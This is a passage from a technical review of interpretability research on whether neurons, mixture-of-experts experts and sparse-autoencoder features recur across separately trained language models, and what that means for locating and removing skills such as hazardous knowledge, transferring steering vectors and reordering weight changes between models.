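McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock, Pizza and simple feed-forward networks all follow one template for modular addition. This template resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if the answer modulo 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, it must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. If it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, it must be 10.

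A prime modulus such as 59 has no exact sets of this kind. McCracken and colleagues prove that a first-layer neuron whose input is a wave of one frequency is instead active on an approximate set of numbers that are close together once the circle is renumbered to suit that frequency. Each frequency rules out some wrong answers, and a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to identify the right one. They trained networks with one to four layers and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly at this rate. They conjecture that the result extends to permutations.

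Under the template, two networks can share an algorithm but not neurons, because the algorithm works with randomly chosen frequencies. One network might use frequencies 3, 11 and 20 while another uses 5, 8 and 26. A neuron tuned to frequency 11 in the first network would then have no counterpart in the second, but researchers could find the second network's neurons with the same frequency analysis. For most skills of a large language model, there is no template this precise to guide the search.

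### Groups of neurons and experts

Neurons also form groups smaller than a layer. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang et al., 2023) reported that neurons specialized for the same function cluster in the same groups, and that this grouping settles earlier in pretraining than the functions of individual neurons. A structure that forms early might also vary less between seeds, but comparing checkpoints of a single training run can't test that.

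In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the developers build the groups in. They replace the feed-forward part of a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. For a token's vector h, the router computes a score for each expert,

g = Ph

where P is a learned matrix with one row per expert. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by a function of the scores. Experts look like natural targets for removal because a router can simply skip them.

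The numbering of experts is as arbitrary as the numbering of neurons, since reordering the experts together with the rows of P does not change the model's output. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) therefore aligns two models in two stages, first matching their experts and then matching the neurons within each pair of experts. After alignment, the researchers could blend the weights of two fine-tuned models in any proportion and keep the loss low. This shows that the models are compatible as wholes, but matched experts could still specialize in different material.

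The most direct test of specialization across seeds comes from an image model. *PRISM* (2026) trains one MoE model to combine what it learns from several existing vision models, called teachers. After matching experts across seeds, the researchers found the same pattern each time, with different teachers activating different groups of experts. The groups were distinct in the early and middle layers and more mixed in the deepest one. The researchers attribute this stability to PRISM's training objective and architecture, so it may not carry over to language models, whose training does not involve several teachers.

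*MoE Pretraining* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for language models. Changing only the parallelism layout (how the training computation is divided among chips) did not affect the model's quality, but it changed the model about 80% as much as a new random seed did, and most routing decisions changed. Tiny rounding differences flipped the choice between two experts with nearly equal scores, and the training runs then diverged. A conventional model with the same number of active parameters was far more stable.

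Different routing does not prove that the experts' specialties differ, because two experts nearly tied for a token may do similar work. Using more, smaller experts made routing much less reproducible but did not make the models' outputs differ more. Neither *PRISM* nor *MoE Pretraining* tested whether a language model's experts for a particular skill, such as writing Python, have counterparts after retraining.

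An expert may also be too broad to represent one skill. *RouterInterp* (2026) identified the 20 features that best predict when the router selects each expert, and grouped them by meaning. In the deepest layer tested, each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. Randomly assigned features would have fallen into only slightly more groups. Switching off an expert to remove one subject would therefore probably damage several others.

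A few experts also seem to be active on almost everything. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites a finding that two to five experts handle 14% to 70% of routing, whatever the subject. Such experts might be easy to find again in a new model, but like entropy neurons, they would be poor targets for removing one skill.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, attribute specialization to the simplicity of the router, which computes its scores as a linear function of a token's vector, g = Ph. Tokens with similar vectors must therefore receive similar scores. Experts specialize because text on different subjects produces different vectors, so their specialization can recur across models only to the extent that the representation of the text does. Tokens with very different vectors can still go to the same experts.

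In the same paper, the researchers fed MoE models various other models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions. Two solutions to the same question written by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different questions written by one model. A search for mathematics experts that uses solutions from a single model might therefore partly find experts that respond to that model's writing style.

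Testing on prompts alone can also mislead, because an expert that seems unimportant while the model processes a prompt may be necessary for generating the answer. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, keeping only 12 of the 32 experts raised the loss on prompts by less than 10% but raised the loss on answers substantially.

How much experts specialize also depends on the model family. *DBES* (2026) reports specialization scores above 1.0 for Qwen models and below 0.6 for DeepSeek and GLM models. Removing a skill by switching off experts is therefore more promising in Qwen models, even if the engineer has to locate the experts again in each one.

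## Learned features as an alternative to neurons

If each feature is a direction across many neurons, two models may share features even when they share few neurons. An engineer who found such a direction in both models could use it to transfer a located skill from one to the other. Anthropic (2023) had given an earlier reason to look beyond neurons, arguing in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because so many neurons are polysemantic. Many researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders.

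### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mainly used this form:

x̂ = D TopK(Ex + e) + d

Here x is the output of one feed-forward layer at one token, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. Each row of the encoder E belongs to one feature and measures how far x points in a particular direction. TopK keeps the k largest measurements and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and e and d are learned constants. Training adjusts E, D, e and d to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

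In Pythia-160M, x has 768 coordinates, and the autoencoder has 32,768 features. It can use only a small number, k, of these features to represent each token, which favors features that correspond to common properties of text. One such feature responds to adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes".

Learned features can match even when neurons don't. In the earlier example of two neurons rotated by 45 degrees, neither mixture had a correlation above 0.71 with either original neuron. If each original neuron is rarely active, an autoencoder trained on the mixtures could recover the original directions, and its features would then match the original neurons almost perfectly.

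### Two autoencoders for one model

Paulo and Belrose trained several autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. The features have no fixed order, so the researchers paired them across autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

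Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia-160M, the overlap was 42%. The Llama autoencoders had four times as many features as the Pythia ones, which by itself tends to lower the overlap, so the difference is not good evidence that larger models have less repeatable features.

A feature without a close match in the other autoencoder can still be meaningful. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model could tell passages that activated the feature from passages that didn't with 87% accuracy. The feature's assigned partner in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

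Paulo and Belrose then compared nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight, only about 1% would have no counterpart (0.58^8 ≈ 0.013). Some features must therefore recur reliably across autoencoders, while others hardly ever do. Rarely active features were the most likely to have no counterpart, although some frequently active ones had none either. This is discouraging for removal methods, because a feature for a narrow skill is likely to be rarely active.

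Training the autoencoder for longer increased the overlap, and allowing more features to be active reduced it. Older designs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty instead of TopK, were more repeatable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that its features are not a complete list of those the model uses.

The language model stayed the same in all these experiments, so the disagreement came entirely from the autoencoders. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two Pythia-160M seeds and finds that 42% of the features match, the two models could still have identical features, because two autoencoders trained on a single model have no more matching features than that.

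Different autoencoder seeds can hide real agreement between two models, but a shared seed can also make the models look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed. Another team had matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 using these autoencoders, and Paulo and Belrose think the result probably depended on the shared seed.

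### Rotating one model into line with another

Lan and colleagues paired features of different models by their activations, then compared how the paired features' decoder directions are arranged in each model, using measures that rotation does not affect. The arrangements were more similar than with random pairings, which suggests that the models' feature spaces have a similar overall structure. But each model had its own autoencoder, so unmatched features could reflect differences between the autoencoders rather than between the models.

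McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied one autoencoder to several models. McCann is an independent researcher who ran the experiments on a single consumer graphics card. The autoencoder came from one seed of Pythia-70M, and McCann tested it on eight other seeds by measuring the explained variance of their residual streams:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖², summed over all tokens

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The average scores on the other seeds ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer, and were negative from the third layer on. At −2.11, the reconstruction error is about three times the error from guessing the average.

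McCann then looked for a rotation that would align the two models. Let A_1 and A_N be tables of activations for the first model and another seed on the same text, with one row per token. The best rotation is

R = the rotation O that minimizes ‖A_N O − A_1‖²

After McCann rotated the other seed's activations by R, the same autoencoder reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99.

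A mismatch of this kind is plausible because almost nothing in a transformer fixes the axes of its residual stream. If a developer rotated every vector in the stream and adjusted all the weights that read from it or write to it, the model would compute nearly the same thing. Random initial weights have no preferred direction either, so there is little reason to expect models trained from two seeds to have the same axes.

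McCann's rotations do look random. For a rotation in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where I is the identity matrix and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so with 512 dimensions the distance ‖R − I‖ should be about 32. The measured average was 31.99. A simple reordering of the coordinates could produce the same distance, but McCann ruled this out: the nearest reordering was still 29.6 away from R.

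If the residual streams of two models differ by a random rotation, each coordinate in one corresponds to a mixture of all the coordinates in the other. This affects the units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues located for grammar, which are residual-stream coordinates. A localizer can still find coordinates that respond to grammar in both models, but they will not match one to one.

Rotating the residual stream does not change a neuron's activation if the neuron's input weights rotate with it. The activation depends on w · x, where w is the input weights and x is the residual stream, and (Qw) · (Qx) = w · x for any rotation Q. Rotation therefore cannot explain why so few neurons recur.

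### How many features survive the rotation

A high explained variance doesn't show that two models share individual features. McCann also tested autoencoders on a tiny model trained to match brackets, where they reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that aligns only the main directions of variation could therefore restore the explained variance in Pythia.

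McCann's comparison of individual features is more informative. The rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activations in two Pythia seeds from close to zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. McCann applied the same autoencoder to both models, so differences between autoencoders cannot have lowered these figures. In most layers, more than half of the features still had no close equivalent at the same place in the other model.

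The figures are uncertain because McCann used only about 65,000 tokens for the autoencoders, compared with 8 billion in Paulo and Belrose's main experiments. One result is also hard to explain. When McCann trained separate autoencoders on the different seeds and compared their decoder directions without any rotation, the average best cosine similarity in the middle layers was 0.91 to 0.93. If the models differ by a random rotation, it should be only about 0.16, the expected best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions.

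McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders do not. Another possibility is that all the autoencoders started from the same random weights and changed little during their short training, as the Gemma Scope case suggests. The paper does not say whether they shared a starting seed.

McCann also argues that the best map between two seeds is a rotation, but fitted only rotations. An unrestricted linear map, like the ones Chen and colleagues fitted between models of different sizes, might work better between seeds.

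The claim that matters most for moving a skill between models, that steering vectors work better in another model after rotation, is untested. McCann built three steering vectors in one Pythia-70M seed, including one for positive or negative sentiment, and added them unchanged to the other seeds. Measured by KL divergence, the vectors changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence measures only the size of a change, not its direction. In a post about the paper, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists better steering after rotation as a prediction. McCann also asks other researchers to check the claim that the rotations are random, and notes that nobody has tested the account on models with more than 10 billion parameters.

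Rotation may also matter for models trained further from the same weights. McCann applied an autoencoder across two checkpoints of a single Pythia-70M training run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000, and it failed, with an explained variance of −0.86. A rotation raised the explained variance to 0.73. This is one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it suggests that a direction can change a lot during extended training, even though the neurons keep the same index numbers.

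### One set of features for two models

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one list of features for both models at once. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. It reads the activations x_A and x_B of two models on the same text and computes a single set of feature activations:

f = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + e)

It then uses f to reconstruct each model separately:

x̂_A = D_A f + d_A and x̂_B = D_B f + d_B

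Each feature therefore has two decoder directions, one per model. Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active features:

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖D_A,i‖ + ‖D_B,i‖), summed over the features i

Here D_A,i and D_B,i are feature i's directions in the two models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both directions are long, the models share the feature. If D_B,i is almost zero, the feature belongs only to model A.

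A crosscoder can compare models with different widths and unrelated axes, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. If the models also have different tokenizers, researchers first have to line up the text, as they do when matching neurons. So far, researchers have mainly used crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned descendants, which is easier because the models start with the same features and axes.

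A crosscoder can misidentify the features that two models share. The penalty shortens every direction, so a feature that model B uses only weakly may have its direction there reduced to zero and appear to belong only to model A. The limited number of features creates the opposite bias, because combining two merely similar features into one shared feature frees a place in the list. A crosscoder also starts from random weights, so a second run might produce a different list.

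Shared features are appealing for a removal method because each one has a direction in both models. An engineer who has linked a feature to a skill in model A could try removing the feature's direction in model B. But the engineer would first have to train a crosscoder on model B, and then check that ablating the direction there removes the skill.

### The renewed case for neurons

Several studies in 2026 argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits. inneratom-ai recounts an experiment by Tigges and colleagues in which keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

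Neurons also avoid the problem that Paulo and Belrose found. They are part of the model, so two researchers who study the same model have the same list of neurons. Using neurons removes the variation that comes from training a second network to find features, but not the differences between models.

Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape that both share. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model containing that neuron, with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved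 version, which had the same size and training data.

The news report also quotes skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

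Shone and Dunlap tested neurons by switching them off and by moving their outputs to other layers. In Part 1 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, they report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This doesn't conflict with McCann's rotations, because the layers of one model all write to the same residual stream, while separately trained models have different streams. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge of a fact can therefore be spread across many neurons even when each neuron has a clear meaning.

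In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples did.

### A clear job without a counterpart

Superposition offered a simple explanation for why few neurons recur across seeds. As Cammarata describes the theory, a network can combine unrelated features in many almost equally good ways, so two seeds would probably combine them differently. But if most neurons have one clear function, this explanation applies to few of them, and something else must explain why only 1% to 5% of neurons pass the universality test.

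One possible reason neurons fail to match across models is that two models can divide the same material differently among their neurons. Suppose a body of text covers ten languages and ten topics, with every combination equally common. Model A has 100 neurons, one for each combination, such as French texts about law. Model B has 20 neurons, ten for languages and ten for topics. Later layers could compute a text's language and topic from either set. Every neuron has one job that a person could describe in a few words, but the highest correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B is only 0.30, so no neuron in either model would be universal.

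An autoencoder trained on model B could find 20 features or 100, depending on how many features it is set up to have and how many can be active at once, so the result doesn't show which division is right. This is close to Paulo and Belrose's view of features as categories that can be divided further.

Cammarata's image models give this explanation some support. Cammarata trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found their neurons broadly understandable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. The general car neuron then has no single counterpart in the larger model, even though the neurons in both are understandable. Because this comparison varies model size, it remains open whether two models of the same size but with different seeds also divide concepts differently.

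A second possible explanation is that neurons share a main function but differ in their details. Cammarata describes neurons that come to detect additional, related patterns during training. One began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". If a neuron in another seed starts with the same pattern but adds different ones, a person might give both neurons the same short description, even though their activations are only modestly correlated. This fits the many Rosetta neurons in Pythia-160M that are each other's best match but fail the universality test.

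A model's neurons can therefore be clear even if few of them recur in other seeds. To find out which explanation accounts for more of the mismatch, researchers could describe every neuron in two seeds of one model and look for pairs across the seeds with the same description but a low correlation. If most neurons have such a partner, an engineer could search a new model for neurons by description instead of correlation, then test them by ablation. If most do not, the engineer would have to expect the new model to divide the skill among a different number of neurons, and switching each one off to have different side effects.

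## What a removal method must repeat on a new model

A removal method that acts on located units has six steps. An engineer collects contrast data, meaning inputs that require the skill and similar inputs that do not. A search ranks the model's units by how differently they respond to the two kinds of input. The engineer then decides how many of the top units to act on, edits them, tests whether the model has lost the skill, and tests whether it has kept its other abilities.

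How much of this work the engineer has to repeat depends mainly on where the new model came from. The table covers lightly tuned descendants, such as chat versions; descendants with long further training, such as CodeLlama; and models trained from scratch.

| Step | Lightly tuned descendant | Descendant with long further training | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast data | Reuse | Reuse, but renew labels based on the old model's answers | As for long further training |
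| Search | Try the old list first | Rerun | Rerun |
| Number of units | Keep, then check | Choose again | Choose again |
| Edit | Same units, same settings | Same kind of edit, new units and settings | As for long further training |
| Test of the lost skill | Same questions, new run | Same questions, new run | Same questions, new run |
| Test of other abilities | Same questions, new run | Same questions, add newly learned skills | Same questions, add newly learned skills |

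Contrast data carry over best when the labels do not depend on the model. Whether a sentence is grammatical does not, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues could use the same sentences for seven models. A search for hallucination neurons, however, needs false answers from the model under study, and these differ between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) put 4,000 factual questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and labeled a question "unknown" for a model if none of its six answers was correct. The labels agreed only moderately between pairs of models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

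If the new model is a lightly fine-tuned version of the old one, the old list of units is worth trying first, since most of the universal neurons in GPT-2 small stayed universal between checkpoints. An ablation test will show whether the list still works, and the engineer can rerun the search if it doesn't.

The number of units and the strength of the edit are harder to transfer. The scale of activations differs between models. In the middle layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension within a class of texts was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Adding noise of a fixed size would therefore badly damage one model and leave the other unaffected. Setting units to zero avoids this problem, but the engineer still has to choose how many.

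Sadeghi and Becker's solution was to compare interventions at the same side effect, which they defined as

K = average over neutral sentences of KL(p_0 ‖ p_T)

Here p_0 is the model's next-token prediction without the intervention, and p_T is its prediction with it. An engineer could borrow this idea and switch off units in each new model until K reaches an agreed limit. The number of units would then differ between models, but the disturbance to unrelated text would be about the same. (Equal disturbance on neutral text does not guarantee equal disturbance on every other task.)

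### The located set changes after a removal

A located set of units can become outdated even on the same model, because removal changes which units a search returns. The evidence comes from *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used circuits to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model.

Their method runs two circuit searches, one on a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and one on a retain set, which represents an ability to keep. The nodes of these circuits are components such as feed-forward layers and the query, key and value matrices of attention heads, although the paper calls them neurons. The method also works out how nodes combine, such as in AND gates, where a node is active only if all its inputs are, and OR gates, where one active input is enough.

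A program then assigns each unit a 1 (keep) or a 0 (edit), so that the forget circuit stops working and the retain circuit keeps working. Suppose the forget circuit works with either A or B, and the retain circuit needs both B and C. Stopping the forget circuit requires setting A and B to 0, but the retain circuit requires B and C to be 1. B is therefore a conflict unit, while A is a forget unit and C is a retain unit. If the forget circuit had needed both A and B, editing A would have been enough, and there would be no conflict.

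Finally, the researchers fine-tune the forget units to change the model's answers to the hazardous questions. They fine-tune the conflict units on both goals at once.

In one experiment, the forget set was WMDP Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, and the retain set was WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on WMDP Cyber fell from 55.5% to 30.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 72.9% to 99.2% because the fine-tuning included WinoGrande questions. But average accuracy on seven other benchmarks fell from 62.4% to 45.8%, a drop that testing only WinoGrande would have missed. The other removal methods in the comparison lowered that average even more.

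After the removal, Chen and colleagues reran the search on the edited model. The table shows the share of units in two of the classes when the forget set was WMDP Cyber.

| Retain set | Forget units before | Forget units after | Conflict units before | Conflict units after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 15.7% | 19.5% | 32.3% | 29.5% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 3.7% | 8.6% | 44.2% | 28.0% |
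| RTE (entailment) | 5.0% | 11.9% | 43.1% | 34.7% |
| Bool (logic) | 3.9% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 16.3% |

These shares do not show which units changed class, but they do give a minimum for how many did. With Bool, the share of conflict units fell by 27.8 percentage points, so at least 27.8% of all units left the conflict class. Repeated runs varied by less than 2 points, too little to explain this drop.

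Chen and colleagues conclude that training the conflict units moved the forget and retain circuits apart. But the fine-tuning taught the model new answers to the hazardous questions, and a circuit search finds the units behind whatever the model currently answers. The circuits may therefore look farther apart because the second search found the units behind the new answers rather than what remains of the old knowledge.

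Under either explanation, the first list no longer describes the edited model, so a developer who wants to repair an incomplete removal or remove a second skill has to search again. The list may also go out of date during the removal, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not track changes during fine-tuning.

Before the removal, forget and conflict units together made up about 48% of all units in each of these four cases. Two unrelated sets of that size would share almost half their members by chance, so only an overlap well above that would suggest that the sets are consistent between models.

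### Searching again on Pythia-410M

An engineer with a list of skill-specific units from one seed of Pythia-410M could look for their counterparts in another seed or repeat the search there. The figures below are rough calculations, not measurements.

Pythia-410M has 98,304 neurons, so locating 1% of them for a skill gives a set of 983. About 5.3% of all neurons have a mutual best match in another seed. At that rate, only about 52 of the 983 would have a counterpart. Neurons for a skill may have counterparts more often than average, because *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* found that recurring neurons are more selective than others. But even at five times the average rate, more than 700 would have no counterpart.

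Matching every neuron in both models over 10 million tokens takes about 10^7 × 98,304², or 10^17, multiplications. The engineer could avoid most of them by looking for counterparts to only the 983 listed neurons. The largest remaining computation would be running the text through both models, which takes roughly one multiplication per weight for each token.

A localizer needs far less text. With 1,000 pairs of sentences and about 10 tokens per sentence, the model processes 20,000 tokens.

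| Task | Tokens | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the localizer | 20,000 | 10^13 |
| Measure the loss on general text before and after the edit | 10 million, twice | 10^16 |
| Find counterparts of the 983 listed neurons | 10 million | 10^16 |
| Match all neurons | 10 million | 10^17 |
| Test how quickly the model relearns the skill | 184 million | 2 × 10^17 |

Carrying over the list therefore takes about 1,000 times as much compute as searching again, and matching all neurons takes about 10,000 times as much. Searching again also gives the engineer a full list of 983 candidates instead of about 52.

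The last row of the table is based on an experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). A model can fail a test even though most of the knowledge is still in its weights, so the researchers took models with 254 million parameters whose knowledge of biology had been removed, trained them on biology again, and measured how quickly the knowledge came back. After RMU, a common removal method, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology to match a model with nothing removed. After the researchers' own method, it needed 92 million, mixed with an equal amount of other text. Training takes about three times as many multiplications per token as reading, and the table's figure for Pythia-410M is calculated on that basis.

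A failed removal shows up early in such a test, but confirming a thorough one takes more computation. Even the full test would take less than 0.1% of the computation used to train Pythia-410M on 300 billion tokens. These amounts of computation would not deter a developer, although the calculation leaves out the time people spend preparing data and judging side effects.

### Does it matter that the units do not recur?

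If repeating the search on a new model takes little effort, a removal method may not need units that recur across models. It may need only a search that works on each model, and the grammar localizer worked on most of the seven it was run on. This optimistic view fits Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that researchers should develop automated methods if models differ in their details.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues also suggest that a freshly located set is useful. They compared their method with fine-tuning all of Zephyr's weights toward the same replacement answers. With SST-2 as the retain set, accuracy on sentiment was 63.2% after full fine-tuning and 91.0% after the localized method. Letting the second stage of their own method change every weight lowered accuracy on sentiment by 26.4 points.

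The pessimistic view is that searches of finished models are unreliable, and that this is harder to fix because units differ from model to model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) cites evidence that models quickly relearn a concept after researchers prune the neurons for it. The paper suggests this may be because the exact part of a trained network that performs a task is very difficult to identify. Few units recur across models, so much of what researchers learn about a neuron's side effects applies only to one model and its descendants.

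Searching a new model for units takes little compute, but the search can return units that hardly matter, as the grammar localizer did for DeepSeek-LLM-7B. An automated method would therefore need an automated test of whether the units matter, so that the list can be rejected if they don't.

A removal method would also need to rank units by how much they affect the model's behavior. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one for changing behavior. For truthfulness, they compared the best detector with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. At the same side effect, the best detector changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much. They studied directions, not neurons, but most localizers also choose units by how well those units distinguish two kinds of input, so these localizers may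 have the same weakness.

The disagreement depends on whether the results of removing a skill are more consistent across models than the units themselves. Researchers could test this by applying one automated method to models that differ only in their random seed, then comparing how much of the skill each model loses, how much else it loses, and how quickly it relearns the skill. If the results are similar, the differences between the models' units matter little. If the results vary widely, a good test result on one model would be weak evidence that the same method is safe on its replacement.

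### Mapping an intervention into another model

Some methods avoid a new search by translating the old intervention. Let h_A and h_B be the residual-stream activations of models A and B on the same text. Researchers fit a linear map between them on ordinary text, without using any examples of the skill:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Suppose an engineer adds a steering vector δ to model A's activations. The corresponding change in model B is

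[M(h_A + δ) + b] − [M h_A + b] = Mδ

The constant b cancels when a change δ is mapped from model A to model B, so the engineer adds Mδ to model B's activations. A linear probe used as a detector in model A computes the score w · h_A. To use it on model B, the engineer needs a separately fitted map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting this map gives a score of (Nᵀw) · h_B plus a constant, so the probe's direction in model B is Nᵀw.

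*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used maps between models to steer large ones with vectors found in small ones, and Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also moved steering vectors between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much of an intervention's effect remains after it is moved to a different model family. They fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma on 12,800 neutral texts, then transferred truthfulness and sentiment directions each way between every pair of models.

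Probes moved from another model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Moved steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. For a direction that makes a model more likely to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, probes kept 89% to 96% and steering vectors kept 30% to 79%.

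Part of this gap comes from the scale. The target models' own probes were almost perfect, and near the top of the scale even a noticeably worse probe gets a similar score. On a scale without this ceiling, the moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65% to 79%, still more than steering did in 9 of 12 cases. The maps were also less accurate on texts about the two concepts than on neutral text, which may have weakened the steering. Even so, a removal method depends on changing the model, which transferred less reliably than probing.

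Within one model family, a direction can work at very different sizes. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that reduces expressions of doubt in the reasoning of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and mapped it into larger Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion. The direction shortened the reasoning and reduced the expressions of doubt at every size tested, but the researchers had to retune its strength for each model, so even this transfer required some new test data.

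Steering does not remove a skill, because it leaves the weights unchanged and anyone who has them can run the model without the added vector. An engineer could make the change permanent by subtracting the component along the mapped direction from every neuron's output weights and from everything else that writes to the residual stream. This would not require a list of neurons. However, Sadeghi and Becker tested only steering, so it is unclear how well a mapped direction would work for deletion.

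*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* notes that the procedure that finds a vector in the small model can also find one directly in the large model. If the engineer still has the contrast data, this is probably easier and more effective than mapping the vector from the small model. Mapping is most useful when the data are no longer available or are too dangerous to share.

### Reordering a weight change to fit a new model

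An engineer can also record a removal as a change in weights and try adding it to the new model. If θ_A is the original model's weights and θ_A′ is its weights after fine-tuning, the change is τ = θ_A′ − θ_A, which researchers call a task vector. Adding τ directly to the weights θ_B of an independently trained model makes little sense, because neurons at the same position in the two models do not have matching functions.

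Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, reorder the change first:

θ_B′ = θ_B + α π(τ)

Here π is a reordering of heads and neurons, and α sets the strength. The method finds π by comparing only the weights of the two original models, without text or images. It pairs feed-forward neurons that have similar weights. It pairs attention heads by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which do not depend on row or column order, and then aligns the rows within each pair.

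The researchers tested this on two image models with the same architecture but different training data. They fine-tuned the old model on a task, moved the change to the new model, and measured the new model's accuracy on that task.

| Task | New model alone | Change added without reordering | Change added after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.0% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.0% | 24.0% | 49.6% |
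| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.4% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.7% |

Reordering prevents the damage and gives a small gain, but most of the skill does not transfer. The fine-tuned old model scored above 95% on every task except textures, so the reordered change closed less than 11% of the gap for satellite images. Gains on text were also modest. Accuracy on SST-2 rose from 50.7%, about the level of guessing, to 56.7%. Using ten labeled examples per class to adjust the strength in each layer raised the gain for house numbers from 3.6 to 10.5 points.

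Low recurrence may be one reason for these small gains. Reordering matches every neuron with one in the other model, even if it has no real counterpart there. If most pairs are poor matches, most of the change affects neurons that do something else. Nobody measured recurrence in these models, so this is a guess.

Rinaldi and colleagues transferred only added skills. They note that subtracting a task vector can suppress a behavior, so an engineer could in principle subtract a reordered change to remove a skill. But a removal that closed only a tenth of the gap would leave the skill largely intact. A single reordering can be reused for any number of changes between the same two models, but it can align only models with the same architecture.

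### Choosing the location before training

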